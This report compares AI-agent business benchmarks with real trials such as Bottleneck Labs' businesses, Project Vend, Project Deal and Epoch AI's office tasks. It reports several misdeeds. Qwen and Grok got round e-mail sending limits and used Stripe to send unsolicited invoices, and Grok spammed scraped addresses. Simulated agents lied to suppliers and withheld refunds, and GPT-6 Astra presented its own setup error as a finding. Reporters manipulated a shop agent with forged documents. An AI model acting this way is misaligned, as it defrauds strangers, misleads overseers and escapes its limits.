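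A 77-hour trial ends before most of the benefits of early spending appear, such as repeat orders, good reviews and learning which adverts work. Claude Fable 5's best company in CEO-Bench lost money in its first month and made millions later. If the run had stopped after a month, it would have ranked below a company that did nothing. The season also affects results, because a business that sells visits from Santa may do well in early December and have no customers in January.

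Charging every business a daily fee, as Vending-Bench 2 does, would not fix the ranking, because each agent would lose the same amount. An idle agent loses in Vending-Bench 2 because other agents make a profit, and a longer trial would give the agents here a chance to do the same. Until one is run, sales and spending are more informative than profit. By revenue, the order would be Fable, Neon, Astra.

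Five businesses per model is also a very small sample. Fable's average loss was $54 smaller than Neon's, but the standard error of that difference is about $83, so their order could easily be due to chance. Astra's lead over Fable could be too. Without the funeral business, Fable's average loss would have been about $128. Only the gap between Astra and Neon, $167 with a standard error of about $54, is probably not due to chance. That gap mostly reflects how much each model spent.

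### Invoices for work nobody ordered

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models got $300, a computer, an e-mail address, a bank account and a way to take card payments. Their only instruction was to make as much money as possible, starting immediately, and the trial lasted 72 hours. The agents had no rule against contacting strangers, and that is mostly what they did.

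Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked public code repositories for problems. It e-mailed free reports to the repositories' owners until it reached its provider's sending limit, then bought a subscription from a second provider, which blocked it after another 113 messages. Qwen then used Stripe, a payments company that e-mails customers when a business issues an invoice, to send 50 invoices to people who had ordered nothing. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. In its recorded reasoning, Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that an invoice was a legitimate way to follow up on a free report.

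Grok 4.5 found the same way around its e-mail limit and sent invoices totalling $81. It had already collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum to advertise a CV-rewriting service. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it learned of the complaints and cancelled all the invoices.

The seven agents sent 2,797 e-mails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites. The only revenue was $5 that Grok paid itself. With so few visitors, the lack of sales is almost no evidence of whether the products were any good. At Fable's conversion rate in Make Me a Million-Bench, 11 visitors would produce 0.2 sales on average.

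Most of the agents were also inactive most of the time, and Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row. An agent loses little by waiting in a simulation, where the next day's customers arrive anyway, but a real business without customers gains nothing from it. The agents spent only $360 of their $2,100, but running the models cost about $2,800, so a profit figure that leaves out computing costs can be badly misleading.

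Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which one agent had 24 hours to expand an existing business, an iPhone app with 61 users. GPT-5.6 Sol made several sound changes to the app's code and then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. Anti-bot defences kept it from posting on forums such as Reddit, and login errors kept it from buying adverts from Apple and Meta.

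As the deadline approached, Sol set up a $99.50 campaign with a service that supplies app testers, to raise its user numbers. It offered the testers an incentive to buy the app, in effect paying them to be customers. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and ended up giving the app away. The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

In simulations, Sol did well in Vending-Bench 2, came first in E-Commerce Bench and made millions in its best run of CEO-Bench. It earned nothing in two real trials. Short deadlines and faults in the setup partly explain this. For instance, a bank's system for issuing cards was broken, and Bottleneck Labs had not tested it properly. But Sol's main problem was reaching customers, and the simulations did not test whether it could get past a bot check or earn the trust of a forum's members.

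The records of simulated runs would have been a better source of warning than the balances. In Vending-Bench 2, agents have lied to suppliers, refused refunds they owed and kept goods they had not paid for, all of which can raise the score. A buyer who had read such records would have been less surprised to see an agent under pressure to make money send false invoices. The records show only a tendency, though, and nobody has tested whether the models that behave worst in simulations also behave worst with real money.

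### Customers who talk the shop out of its money

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent did not have to find customers, because they already worked there. It chose the products, set the prices, ordered stock and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

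The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. Employees persuaded the agent to hand out discount codes, and it then gave others discounts after they had seen the full price. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than they had cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind.

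This was hard to predict from Andon Labs' simulated shop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, made a profit in most of its runs in the first version of Vending-Bench, which used a formula to simulate customers. Those customers couldn't plead for a discount or point out that a colleague had received one. Selling below cost is a different kind of mistake, which a pricing test might well have caught.

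Among the bargaining tests, Microsoft's comes closest to reproducing what went wrong at the shop, because it includes counterparts that try to manipulate the agent. TERMS-Bench offers weaker evidence of the problem, since the models in it seemed to concede too much in response to friendly messages. But an agent in TERMS-Bench bargains with one party whose interests clearly oppose its own, while the shop's agent also tried to help its customers, who took advantage of that.

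In a second phase, Anthropic used newer Claude models and gave the agent better records of customers and costs, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a manager agent, which was of limited use. It cut the number of discounts, but it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment far more often than it refused them. Both agents were Claude models, and a manager can't do much to correct a shopkeeper that has the same weakness.

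Customers who deliberately try to make a shop fail can do far more damage. The *Wall Street Journal* put a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025, and its reporters talked the agent into setting every price to zero and ordering a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. When a second agent, acting as chief executive, tried to restore order, a reporter produced forged company documents that appeared to remove it from power. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

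The forged documents were a problem of both bargaining and security. The agent needed to check who had authority to change its instructions, and tests of finding flaws in code don't measure that. AnonVul, the suite of flaws in firms' own rules, is somewhat closer because its agents have to work out what each user should be allowed to do. But those agents look for gaps in somebody else's system and never have to notice a person using a gap against them.

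### Agents that traded their owners' belongings

Anthropic's Project Deal comes closest to a bargaining test with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each got $100 and an agent based on a Claude model. The agent interviewed its owner about what to sell, what to buy and how to negotiate. It then posted offers, haggled with the other agents and closed deals without asking its owner again. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

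Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5, without telling them which model they had. Opus got better prices on average, both buying and selling, and closed more deals. People's instructions about style, such as to bargain hard, had no clear effect on the results.

Project Deal is the most encouraging of these trials for anyone who hopes to predict real results from a bargaining score, because the weaker model fell short in its bargaining, which a separate test could probably have shown. But the conditions were favourable. The job was almost entirely bargaining, and the people on both sides were colleagues with little reason to cheat. The two models also differed so much in general ability that a mathematics test might have ranked Opus above Haiku just as well.

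The owners did not notice the difference. Those with Haiku rated their deals about as fair as those with Opus did. A shop owner who judged deals by how fair they seemed could keep a weak negotiator for years without seeing the prices a better one would have got. A controlled test can reveal this loss because the researcher knows both sides' limits.

### Office tasks at Epoch AI

An agent's failures are easier to understand in trials with real work than in trials with real money, because an employer can say what was wrong with the work, while a bank balance shows only the result. Epoch AI has therefore tested agents on tasks from its own staff's jobs. Its researcher Anson Ho started with his own job in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), and the agents failed every task he gave them.

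In October, the organisation tested six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a list of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet. An agent's score is the share of those requirements that its work meets, and only a score of 100 percent means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the agent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65 percent.

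Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65 percent of the way to automation, because the agents may be meeting the easier requirements. If a task had 20 requirements, an agent that met 65 percent of them would leave seven faults for a person to find and fix. Even an agent that met each requirement 95 percent of the time would meet all 20 only 36 percent of the time, if success on each were independent of the others.

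The agents did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that called for judgement. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a short limit on the tested models' answers that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow, but it put too much into a chart, which made it hard to read.

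Tests of separate skills might miss a mistake like Astra's. Astra could set up and run an experiment and analyse the results, but it failed to identify its own setup as their cause. A benchmark that tests experimental design and data analysis in separate tasks would supply clean data for the analysis, so an error in the design could not carry over. AnonVul, however, did record a similar failure, in which agents misjudged their own results.

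In November, Hong tested six models again, this time with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among them, and none met the standard for employees. The index that these two models lead is still somewhat useful for ranking, since in October the closed models near its top did better than the open-weight ones, which struggled even with well-defined tasks. But Epoch AI could not learn from the index whether the best model was good enough, which an employer needs to know before handing over the work.

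Agents sometimes meet this demanding standard. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. Removing tasks that agents can do keeps the test useful, but it also means "no model met the standard" will remain true for longer than it would with a fixed set of tasks.

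### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives a much more optimistic picture. It consists of 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, such as product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the freelancers took 29 hours on average and charged about $600. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects where they judge the agent's to be at least as good.

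When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent was Manus with 2.5 percent, or six projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8 percent, as Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported. Scores have since risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | about 10 |
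| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2.

Some of this progress comes from changes to the harness. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had only one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. The index's developers later installed more programs and allowed far more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 percent. The July results used a further improved harness. Scores for an old model in the newest harness would show how much of the rise is due to the models, but nobody has published any.

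Fable 5.2 matched a paid professional on 41 percent of these projects but met the employee standard on none of Epoch AI's measures of whether a model could take over Epoch's own work. The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. For each freelance project in the index, the agent receives a complete description and all the necessary files, and it hands in one finished product. An employee also has to find out what is wanted, fit the work to the organisation's habits and respond to comments. In addition, the index's judges compare the agent's work with what one freelancer actually delivered, which may have faults, while Epoch AI requires a model to meet every item on its list.

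Percentages from different tests of real work are hard to compare. In February 2026, the best score was 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index, 30 percent on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 74 percent on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Depending on the test, the best agents could look almost useless or nearly as good as professionals. Brand and Burnham expect agents to become more useful as scores on all three rise. But they think that even very high scores would not show that agents could do whole jobs, only that people would delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking.

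For three recent models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general index, matched results in freelance work more closely than results in running a shop. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had 169 points on the index in October, and both scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work. Claude Fable 5.2, with 174 points, scored almost twice as high on the freelance test. But in Vending-Bench 2, which tests running a shop, Astra finished far ahead of both Claude models.

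The July results show a similar split. Claude Fable 5 did best on the freelance projects, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 with 6.3 percent. The three models ranked in the same order on CEO-Bench that month, but GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Fable 5 on Vending-Bench 2. Three models are too few to show much, and the difference between 8.3 and 6.3 percent is only five projects. If the pattern is real, it may be because agents do much of their work in CEO-Bench and the freelance projects by writing code and using software, while in Vending-Bench 2 they mostly write e-mails.
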